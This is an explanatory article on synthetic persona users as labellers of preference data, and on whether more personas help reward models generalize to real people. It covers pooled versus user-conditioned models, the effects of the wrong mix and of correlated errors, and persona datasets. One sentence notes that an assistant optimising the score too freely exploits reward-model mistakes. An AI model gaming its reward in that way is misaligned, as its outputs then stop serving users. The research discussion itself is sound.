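# Does greater persona diversity in synthetic preference data help reward models generalize to real users?

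## Synthetic users, preference data and reward models

Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant in stages. The model first learns to continue text, then to follow instructions, and later, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to give the kind of answer people like. Nobody can write down a formula for what people like, so developers collect comparisons in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. They use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any response by how much people would like it, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher.

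Language models now make many of the choices recorded in preference data. In the method considered here, a developer writes a description of a made-up person, called a persona, tells a language model to play that person, and records which response it chooses. A language model used this way is called a synthetic user, or simulated user. A developer can create thousands of them in an afternoon, but they may not choose as real people would.

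### Preference pairs and the score behind them

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response a given user prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Comparisons are useful because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer.

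To get from picks to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and leads of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the difference matters. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

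The reward model supplies the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe, in which developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs one number. They run the chosen and rejected responses through the model and penalise it by $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the penalty by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Most developers make only one pass through the data because the model otherwise starts to memorise it.

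Developers can use the finished reward model to pick the best of several candidate responses or to train the assistant itself. During training, they add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because an assistant that optimises the score too freely tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the tuned assistant's probability of producing the response divided by the starting model's. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can fit the assistant directly to the pairs. Some work on synthetic users, such as *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), trains an assistant with a method from this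 family and reports how often people like its answers. Such results provide evidence about the quality of the synthetic preferences, but they don't directly measure a reward model's accuracy.

### From a persona to a training label

Here is the synthetic route on one invented case.

1. Write a persona. Rosa is 61, drives a school bus in a small town, and reads answers on her phone between runs.
2. Pick a prompt: "My knee hurts when I climb stairs. What should I do?"
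3. Generate two responses. Response A runs to five paragraphs on likely causes, with a table of exercises. Response B is three sentences: rest it, try one exercise, see a doctor if it swells or lasts more than two weeks.
4. Give a language model the persona, the prompt and both responses, and ask which one Rosa would prefer. It picks B.
5. Store the pair with its label, repeat for other personas and prompts, and train the reward model on the result.

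The label is a language model's guess about what a person like Rosa would choose, made without asking any bus drivers. Label fidelity is how often such guesses match the choices of the real people they represent.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) generated 317,200 pairs of responses for *PERSONA*, 200 for each of 1,586 personas based on US census data, using 3,868 prompts from PRISM. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The researchers took a shortcut in labelling by assuming that the persona would prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 judged the pairs while playing the personas, it agreed with that assumption 96% of the time, which is not too surprising since it had written both responses.

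Castricato and colleagues checked GPT-4's choices against those of 80 people, whom they asked to imitate 20 of the personas. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Because the participants were also imitating personas like Rosa, this supports the claim that people and GPT-4 imagine her in much the same way, but it doesn't show what someone in Rosa's position would pick for herself. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

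### Why developers use synthetic users

The most obvious reason to use synthetic users is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a language model costs under a cent. At those rates, labels for all 317,200 pairs in PERSONA would cost at least $317,000 from humans and less than $3,200 from a model. Recruitment is also difficult, because a personalised dataset needs many choices from each of many people, and people rarely give many. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that participants in PRISM had 5.7 conversations each on average.

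Privacy adds to the shortage. Assistants' conversations with enormous numbers of people would show a good deal about individual tastes, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, say that privacy and consent make detailed records of them hard to collect and release. New users have no record at all, which designers of recommender systems call the cold-start problem. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of such systems, covers simulators that fill in the missing history with plausible invented behaviour.

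Lambert offers a contrary rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Tired annotators sometimes click the wrong answer, but those errors average out with enough annotators. If a language model systematically favors, say, long answers with headings, that bias can recur across its labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Personas change the model's instructions but not the model itself, so the bias may remain.

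### One score for everybody, or one for each user

A second invented persona, Daniel, is 24 and studies physiotherapy. In character as Daniel, the language model picks response A, the long one with the table. The training data now contains two opposite labels for the same pair.

A pooled reward model gives everybody the same score because it receives no information about who is asking. The best it can do with Rosa and Daniel is to score A and B equally and predict 50%. Lee and colleagues make the same point with one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones, where the pooled score falls between their preferences and suits neither user.

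When the groups differ in size, the result is worse for the smaller one. Suppose 80% of the personas choose like Rosa and 20% like Daniel. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives B a reward $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than A's, so the reward model ranks B first for every user, including those like Daniel, who prefer A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data covering all pairs evenly, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule orders options by how often, on average, each beats the others, and ignores how much each win matters to the voter. In their example, a college-admissions assistant's customers come mostly from well-off families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention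 it less. This helps most users a little but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

A pooled model combines personas' preferences like votes, so adding more personas like Daniel helps with real users only if it brings the combined result closer to the one real users would produce.

A user-conditioned reward model takes in something about the user as well, such as a few past choices. The common design learns a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each user $u$ a set of weights over them:

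$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and each $\phi_k$ scores one style of answer. If $\phi_1$ rewards brevity and $\phi_2$ rewards technical detail, Rosa might get weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and Daniel the reverse. For a new person, the shared functions stay fixed, and a handful of that person's choices is enough to estimate the weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on this design and starts from an ordinary pretrained reward model. The personalised version has to outperform that model on data from people who disagree.

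In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies reporting gains from personalised models and others finding that pooled models match or exceed them.

### What "generalize" can mean

Saying that a reward model generalizes can mean that it works on new prompts from users in its training data, or that it works for new users. Performance on the two can differ greatly, as a comparison in *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows. The comparison used summaries of Reddit posts, labeled so that a majority group always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Each method's score is the share of pairs on which it ranked the preferred summary higher, so guessing gets 50%.

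| Method | New pairs, known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model (DPO) | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalised method, fitted to each known user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, after ten choices from each new user | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The earlier personalised method performs very well on users it has seen but no better than the pooled method on new users. PAL recovers almost all of that performance from ten of a new user's choices. However, the test used two groups that choose by response length, which is about the easiest population to design, so the 91.6% is weak evidence about ordinary people, whose preferences are more complicated.

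For a reward model trained only on synthetic users, every real person is a held-out user, meaning someone who contributed no training data. The model must also generalize from simulated people to real ones, and tests that use only synthetic data can't measure how well it does this. Castricato and colleagues, for example, set aside 868 prompts, which lets them check transfer to new questions, but the preferences used as correct answers there are also synthetic.

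What the reward model is supposed to predict also matters. The target could be average preference (the response most people would choose) or individual preference (the response a particular person would choose). Liu and colleagues add the preferences of a subgroup as a third option, and treat the choice of target as the central statistical problem.

A reward model can predict individual choices fairly well without knowing much about the individual. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which grades responses against individual users' stated needs, reward models reached 70–75% without seeing the user's profile. People's personal criteria overlap with things almost everyone wants, such as a clear structure. The remaining gap of more than 20 points reflects preferences specific to the user. So if a reward model trained on synthetic users reaches 72% on real people, it may have learned what most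 people like and nothing from the differences between its personas.

### How many personas, and how different

Persona count is the number of distinct personas that supply labels, and persona spread is how much their preferences differ. A developer can raise the count without changing the spread. For example, a thousand personas could have different names, home towns and jobs but all like short, friendly answers. The spread would be close to zero, and the reward model would be trained on one preference a thousand times. Rosa and Daniel are only two personas, but their preferences differ much more. Singh and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring how often their synthetic users disagreed about the same prompts.

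Kang formalizes the distinction for user-conditioned models with shared scoring functions and individual weights. Learning reaches the fastest possible rate exactly when the users' weights span every direction of preference that could change which response is best for someone. If the two directions are brevity and technical detail, two users who weigh them in different proportions span the whole plane, while a thousand who weigh them in the same proportion span only a line. The theorem assumes that users answer from their own true preferences, as real people more or less do. It carries over to personas only if a language model playing Daniel answers with Daniel's weights, or something near them.

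Experiments confound the number and variety of personas with the amount of data. If each persona labels 100 pairs, going from 100 personas to 1,000 also multiplies the training set by ten, and any improvement in the reward model might come entirely from the extra pairs. To isolate the effect of diversity, experiments have to hold the number of preference pairs fixed and test whether a larger or more varied set of personas gives a reward model that better predicts the choices of held-out real people. Developers could also use a small amount of real preference data to calibrate the synthetic users, either by correcting their labels or by giving more weight to those who choose as real people do, and this may help more than adding another thousand personas.

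## Why more varied personas could help, and what limits the gain

The main argument for using many varied personas comes from robotics. Robots learn slowly and break things, so engineers train them in simulators and then find that the real world differs from the simulator in ways they didn't anticipate. Developers who train reward models on synthetic users have much the same problem, because real users can also behave in unanticipated ways.

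### Domain randomization

Engineers who use domain randomization train a model in many simulated worlds that differ at random, hoping that reality falls within the range, instead of trying to build one perfect simulator. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in camera images using only rendered scenes with random, unrealistic textures. On real images, it located objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to grasp them amid clutter.

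In FSPO, Singh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to users. They treat each user as a separate environment with its own reward function, so a model trained on enough different synthetic users should generalize to a real user whose preferences fall somewhere between those seen in training.

The analogy with random textures is limited because a persona can change the label, as it did for Rosa and Daniel. This matters most for pooled models. A random texture doesn't affect the label, since a mug is in the same place whatever the table looks like. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes this by treating an image as dependent on a relevant property $x$, such as the object's position, and an irrelevant one $e$, such as its texture. If the label doesn't depend on $e$, training across many values of $e$ teaches the network to ignore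 it. A pooled reward model can't treat differences between personas as noise in the same way, so its scores depend on which personas are in the pool.

According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), roboticists usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it further, so that the randomized versions cover the variation found in reality. Many of the policies they train have memory, which lets them adapt to the environment they are in. The nearest equivalents in preference modelling would be calibrating personas against real preference data and conditioning the reward model on the user.

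Results outside the randomized range are less encouraging. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to use software tools on data containing 16 kinds of deliberate fault, such as typos, decoy tools and misleading descriptions. They then tested it on runtime errors, such as timeouts, which they had left out of the training data. Compared with the same model trained on clean data, the varied training closed only about 27% of the gap. So variety of one kind can help a little with variety of another, and personas who differ in the wrong respects may still be of some use.

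### Each user as a task

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, gives a more precise argument, and it applies to user-conditioned models. In meta-learning the developer trains on many small tasks. For each one the model sees a few solved examples and has to get the next one right. Singh and colleagues treat each user as a task, so a training step goes like this:

1. Pick a synthetic user and show the model a few of that user's choices.
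2. Have the model predict the same user's choice on a different pair.
3. Update the model according to how wrong it was.

In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta(\text{new pair judged by } u \mid \text{a few choices by } u)\right]$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the prediction penalty and the averages run over users $u$ and their pairs. A real person is then one more task. A handful of choices carries limited information, though. Singh and colleagues note that $N$ binary choices can separate at most $2^N$ kinds of user, which is 16 for four choices and 256 for eight.

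This only works if the model has to use the choices. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model that can solve every training task without looking at the examples tends to do so, and never learns to adapt. One example in the paper is a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and past responses to medication, with each patient as a task. The system can memorise the training patients and ignore their medical histories. It then does very well on those patients, but on new ones it does no better than an ordinary model trained on everyone's data together.

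Synthetic users could cause the same failure if their personas hardly disagree, because a single score then fits them all and the model has nothing to learn from anyone's past choices. They could also cause it if the prompt reveals the persona. Singh and colleagues mix questions anyone might ask with questions tied to a trait, such as an older person asking about retirement. A model could guess the persona from the second kind of question alone. The model has to use past choices when different personas prefer different responses to the same prompt.

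However, disagreement helps only if the tasks also share structure. If personas chose by coin flip, they would disagree a great deal, but ten of Rosa's choices would not help predict her eleventh, or anyone else's choices. In the design with shared scoring functions and individual weights, the functions are the shared structure and the weights vary between personas. Singh and colleagues wanted their synthetic users to overlap for this reason, and regenerated data when users disagreed too much.

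In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a toy setting to study how many training tasks a model needs to generalize to new ones. They varied the number of distinct tasks while holding the total amount of training data fixed, a control that persona experiments also need. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers defining a linear relationship. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, saw up to 16 noisy examples of the relationship and predicted the next value.

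With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones, behaving as if no other tasks existed. With more tasks it improved on new ones and eventually came close to the best possible method. Raventós and colleagues also increased the data per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data helped on new tasks, but below it, the data tied the transformer more closely to its training tasks.

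This is probably the best evidence that the number of tasks matters in its own right, but the conditions were favorable. The training and test tasks came from the same distribution, and every label was correct apart from random noise. The threshold shouldn't carry over to personas, because these transformers were trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about people. The threshold also changed with task difficulty and network size. The harm from extra data might still carry over. With too few personas, collecting more pairs from each one could make a reward model worse on new people.

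### Three sources of error

With personas, unlike regression problems, the training distribution and the labels can both be wrong. It helps to separate these from the problem of having too few personas. Take one prompt with responses A and B, and let

- $p$ be the share of real users who prefer A,
- $\hat q_N$ be the share of the developer's $N$ personas who pick A,
- $q$ be the share who would pick A if the developer made unlimited personas by the same recipe,
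- $q^*$ be the share who would pick A among real people matching those unlimited personas.

The error in the synthetic data is then

$$\hat q_N - p = \underbrace{(\hat q_N - q)}_{\text{too few personas}} + \underbrace{(q - q^*)}_{\text{wrong labels}} + \underbrace{(q^* - p)}_{\text{wrong mix}}$$

Adding personas reduces only the term for too few personas, because the other two terms don't depend on the number of personas, $N$. If the personas are independent draws, the typical size of that term is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. With $q = 0.3$, that is 4.6 percentage points for 100 personas and about half a point for 10,000.

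A persona pool can contain every type of user in the wrong proportions, or it can lack some types altogether. The second problem is worse, because a developer can give rare types more weight but can't reweight types that never appear. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, therefore argue for covering the full range of people first and then resampling to the desired proportions. They used an automated search to write programs that generate personas with wide coverage. On a personality questionnaire, 100 personas from the best program covered 62.9% of the range of answers from 1,000 real people, against 51.5% for personas drawn from a dataset built on US demographic statistics, so matching a population's demographics evidently doesn't guarantee a matching spread of answers.

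Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether adding personas makes simulated answers cover more of the range of human answers. They had eight language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They measured coverage as the share of human respondents with at least one persona inside their neighbourhood, which extended far enough to include a fixed number of their nearest fellow respondents. Going from 50 personas to 1,100 barely raised coverage, whereas sampling more real people raised it quickly. Coverage varied much more between models, from 0.06 to 0.80, so the choice of language model seems to matter more than the number of personas it plays.

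This result warrants caution. The models were mostly open-weight and of modest size, and none were frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Answering a personality questionnaire is also a different task from choosing between two responses. Finally, the personas were random combinations of attributes rather than descriptions of the human respondents, so some of the mismatch may come from how the personas were built rather than from how well the models played them.

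**Wrong labels.** Even when the personas represent the right people, the language model may mislabel their preferences. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two open-weight models the attributes of real US respondents to the World Values Survey and compared over 70,000 answers with the respondents' own. Adding the persona brought no clear overall improvement and in many cases significantly reduced agreement. Agreement hardly changed on most questions, and the losses were mainly on a few questions and among underrepresented subgroups, the people developers usually add personas to represent.

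Synthetic labels can understate or exaggerate the differences between people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarises earlier work as consistently finding that simulated samples vary too little and that they flatten or caricature groups. Xiao and colleagues found strong caricature in the models that followed persona instructions best. These models produced gaps of more than six standard deviations between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait, while psychologists consider a gap of two huge. Such a model would still get the highest score on a check that only tests whether the "introverted" persona scores as more introverted.

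### When the pool has the wrong proportions

An invented example shows how the wrong mix affects a pooled reward model. Suppose 60% of real users prefer a concise answer and 40% prefer a detailed one, but in the synthetic pool the proportions are 30% and 70%. Each persona perfectly copies its type, so no labels are wrong.

A pooled Bradley-Terry model fits the data best when its predicted probability for an answer equals the observed share of choices for that answer. Trained on real users, it would score the concise answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Trained on the personas, it would give a difference of $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$, which reverses the ranking. On pairs like this one, the persona-trained model would predict 40% of real choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

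| Personas | Learned score difference (concise minus detailed) | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.85 | ±0.22 |
| 10,000 | −0.85 | ±0.02 |
| Correct value | +0.41 | |

Going from 100 personas to 10,000 makes the estimate ten times more precise, but it is still wrong. A tiny pool is, if anything, slightly safer, because the concise type has a majority in about 5% of random draws of ten personas, and the model then gets the ranking right by luck. Reweighting the personas to 60/40 would fix this case if the developer knew the real proportions.

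Even with the correct proportions, the pooled model learns only the majority's preference, however badly the other 40% need the detail, as with the Pell Grant. A better way of fitting the scores can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when something affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, no method can always recover the ordering of responses by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. They call such factors hidden context, and the user's identity is one example in a pooled model.

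Some disagreement is harmless, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every response. Personas who vary randomly around a shared taste should therefore cause few problems for a pooled model, but personas who fall into distinct types can.

Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that A beats B becomes

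$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ marks a response that people disagree about. The researchers tried this on a dataset in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without knowing which label followed which rule. It can therefore warn a developer that personas disagree. It can't reveal that they disagree in the wrong proportions, because a 30/70 pool has a perfectly consistent distribution of its own.

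### Why a user-conditioned model is more forgiving

A user-conditioned model trained on the same 30/70 pool can still infer a new user's type from a few choices. Suppose that people of either type choose according to their type 90% of the time. The model starts with odds of 0.3 to 0.7 that a new real user is the concise type. If the user picks a concise answer, that choice multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, giving about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%. After a second concise choice, the probability is 97%. A model that started from the correct 60/40 split would be at 99%, so two choices nearly remove the error caused by the wrong mix.

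If the pool contains no concise type, the starting odds are zero and stay zero however many choices the user makes. A user-conditioned model therefore needs a pool that covers the types of users it will serve, while a pooled model needs those types in the right proportions.

The transformers in the regression experiment did this when trained on few tasks, matching each new problem to the known tasks that fitted it best. When trained on enough tasks, they also solved problems unlike any they had seen. The coverage requirement is therefore less strict than the zero in the example implies, as long as the pool is rich enough for the model to learn the general pattern.

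This tolerance still depends on the labels. A user-conditioned model learns from the personas how one choice predicts another, and the language models that produce the labels may get those links wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites Shi and Haupt (2026), who found that simulated philosophers' answers correlate too strongly across questions. If every persona that prefers concise responses also likes a casual tone, the model will predict that a real person who picks two short responses wants a casual tone too.

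The gain also depends on real people differing in ways a model can learn from their choices, and the evidence for this is discouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* splits each user's reward function into a part shared across the population and a personal part. On 60 synthetic personas designed to have conflicting preferences, one shared function predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each persona's own function predicted 91%. On real data from PRISM and from Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions. For new real users with five choices each, fitting a personal part lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points compared with using the shared part alone.

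The researchers then added an artificial preference to the PRISM data and recovered it, raising accuracy from 54% to 83%. Each person's data was therefore enough to detect a strong signal, though a weaker or more complicated one could have gone undetected. This suggests that sharply different synthetic users may train a model to detect differences that are much fainter in real users.

### How many personas does a pool really contain?

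The sampling calculation so far has treated personas as independent, but a single language model usually plays all of them, and its biases can recur in every persona's labels. A shared bias can change which response wins, while independent errors are fairly harmless to a ranking. For example, if each persona flips its choice at random 10% of the time, a 60/40 split becomes 58/42 and the same response stays ahead.

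Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose $N$ personas each make an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The average of the errors then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)r\right)$$

With independent errors the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of personas. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, meaning how many independent personas would be as informative as the pool:

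$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ and stops. The values of $r$ below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Personas | Effective number, $r = 0.05$ | Effective number, $r = 0.2$ | Effective number, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,500 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

At $r = 0.2$, the first ten personas provide over 70% of the independent information that a pool of any size could contain, and increasing the pool from 100 to 1,500 adds almost nothing. This is information about the average preference, so the limit applies mainly to pooled models. A user-conditioned model could still gain from the later personas if they represented new types of users.

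The best available guide to $r$ comes from studies of language models as judges, which give their own verdicts rather than playing personas. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five open-weight models, each prompted in two styles, judge preference pairs with trusted labels. The ten judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4.

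Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more would raise that to at most about 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have reached.

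These panels used several different models. Personas played by one model are closer to a single judge given many prompts, and their errors look more correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of model and prompt and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings from a model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and for the most correlated model, ten more ratings raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. A pool of nearly identical personas may add little more than repeated ratings do.

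However, the judges in these studies were all trying to give the same correct answer, while a persona prompt is supposed to change the answer. Persona instructions could therefore make errors less correlated, at least when the description is relevant to the question. When it isn't, the model probably defaults to the same preferences regardless of persona, and the errors become correlated again. None of these studies measured $r$ for personas, so a persona pool's effective number could be well above or below five.

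The judge studies suggest that a developer might gain more by dividing 1,500 personas among several different language models than by writing another 1,500 for the same one. This approach has a drawback if the extra models are weaker. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six frontier judges, but three of those frontier judges on their own reached 93.3%.

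## Making the personas: how many, from what source, and how to measure their spread

It is no longer hard to produce large numbers of persona descriptions for a language model to play. *MatrAIx* (2026) presents 8.3 billion persona records, about one for each person alive, all with the same 1,290 fields. Developers still have to decide how many facts to include about each made-up person and where to get them. They then have to check that the personas prefer different things, because billions of descriptions could lead to only a handful of distinct choices.

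### Where the facts come from

Census data is the natural starting point for personas that should resemble a country's population. Published census tables mostly give separate totals, such as how many people are 61 and how many drive buses, but not how many are both. Castricato and colleagues avoided this problem by using the US Census Bureau's microdata, in which each row holds one real person's survey answers. They sampled attributes from these rows and had GPT-4 remove combinations that made no sense, about 8.5% of the total. They then added scores for the Big Five, the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, and picked values, quirks and mannerisms from their own list. GPT-4 filled in open-ended parts such as lifestyle. The demographic core of the 1,586 personas in PERSONA is therefore close to real people, but the quirks are not based on comparable data. The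 only check against people was the one with 80 imitators.

Web text yields far more personas, with less control over who they are. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built PersonaHub, a collection of a billion personas. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they used two methods. In one, a language model derives a persona from a web text, so a page about wound dressings might yield a nurse. In the other, the model starts from an existing persona and follows relationships, so the nurse might lead to a patient or a ward manager. The descriptions are short, with an average of about four attributes each by GPT-4o's count in *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Ge and colleagues used the collection to generate maths problems, instructions and game characters, where over-representing some kinds of people hardly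 matters. It would matter for a pooled reward model, whose scores depend on the proportions.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas start from official statistics. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe four stages:

1. Draw a score for each Big Five trait and turn it into a phrase, so that high openness becomes a line about curiosity and art.
2. Draw age, education, job, marital status and location from a statistical model of census tables and administrative records, which is meant to keep realistic combinations together.
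3. Give all of this to a language model, which writes a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. Have a language model write nine short descriptions of the same person, for example as a patient, a traveller or a cook.

The last stage affects the advertised persona counts. NVIDIA advertised 600,000 personas in *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), but the release held 100,000 records with six persona descriptions each. The US set had grown to 6 million by October 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), and Meyer and Corneil put the whole collection at roughly 53 million across seven countries. Such figures may refer to people or to descriptions, so anyone relying on them should check which.

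Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared a million Korean records from this family with official Korean statistics. Age, sex and province matched almost perfectly, with the average province off by 0.06 percentage points. Combinations of attributes matched less well. For example, the shares of engineering and humanities graduates who operate plant and machinery differ by 14.8 points among real graduates but by only 1.0 point among the personas. Female personas also held two to three times women's real share of male-dominated jobs, although whether this counted as a failure depended on how Bae sorted the job titles. The likely reason, given in the dataset's documentation, is that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's job separately, with no interactions.

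Whether personas should keep real-world combinations of traits depends on what they are for. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) drew occupations independently of region because early versions of their personas stereotyped Swiss people as watchmakers or software engineers. This makes unusual personas more common, which suits a developer who wants coverage for a user-conditioned model. A developer who wants a pooled model to reflect a country's actual mix would have to correct for this, for instance by giving some personas more weight.

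### Two attempts at richer personas

Wang and colleagues built DeepPersona because most persona collections hold fewer than 30 attributes per person. They had a language model filter conversations between people and chatbots, keeping 62,224 exchanges in which knowing the person would improve the answer. It then extracted attributes from these exchanges and arranged them in a tree of 8,496 nodes, where "vegan", for example, falls under "food preference", which falls under "lifestyle".

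The program first takes a persona's age, gender, job and location from fixed tables, because a language model tends to pick majority defaults. The model then writes values, an outlook on life and a few life events that fit. Next, the program picks more attributes from the tree, 50% closely related to this core, 30% moderately related and 20% distant, and the model fills in each one based on what it has already written. A finished persona has around 200 attributes.

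DeepPersona compares simulated answers with real ones on six World Values Survey questions in six countries, using 100 simulated respondents per country. Its main measure is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. In the US, a prompt that gave only the respondent's country scored 0.58, personas from the earlier OpenCharacter collection scored 0.37, and DeepPersona's scored 0.33. DeepPersona's personas had the smallest gap in all six countries. Still, a score of 0.33 means that, at some point on the answer scale, the shares of simulated and real people answering at or below that point differ by about 33 percentage points.

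A second test, on a personality questionnaire, deserves less weight because the paper's figures for Argentina match those for India, both for DeepPersona and for the country-only prompt. This looks like a mistake in the table.

*SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) took the details from real people instead. The researchers collected public posts from the social network Bluesky, kept users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, and removed names, links and contact details. A 27-billion-parameter language model then read each user's posts and wrote a first-person life story. The resulting pool has 650,000 users, and the researchers used about 3,000 of them.

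Bluesky users are not a cross-section of Americans, so the researchers matched them with survey respondents. They had a language model answer demographic questions several times in character as each user, then paired each respondent in two Pew surveys with the most similar persona. They compared these personas with Anthology, a set of life stories that a language model invented without basing them on real people. Distance is how much of the simulated answer distribution would have to shift, and how far, to match the real one.

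| | Anthology | Synthia | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real answers, first survey | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Distance from real answers, second survey | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Consistency across related questions, first survey | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
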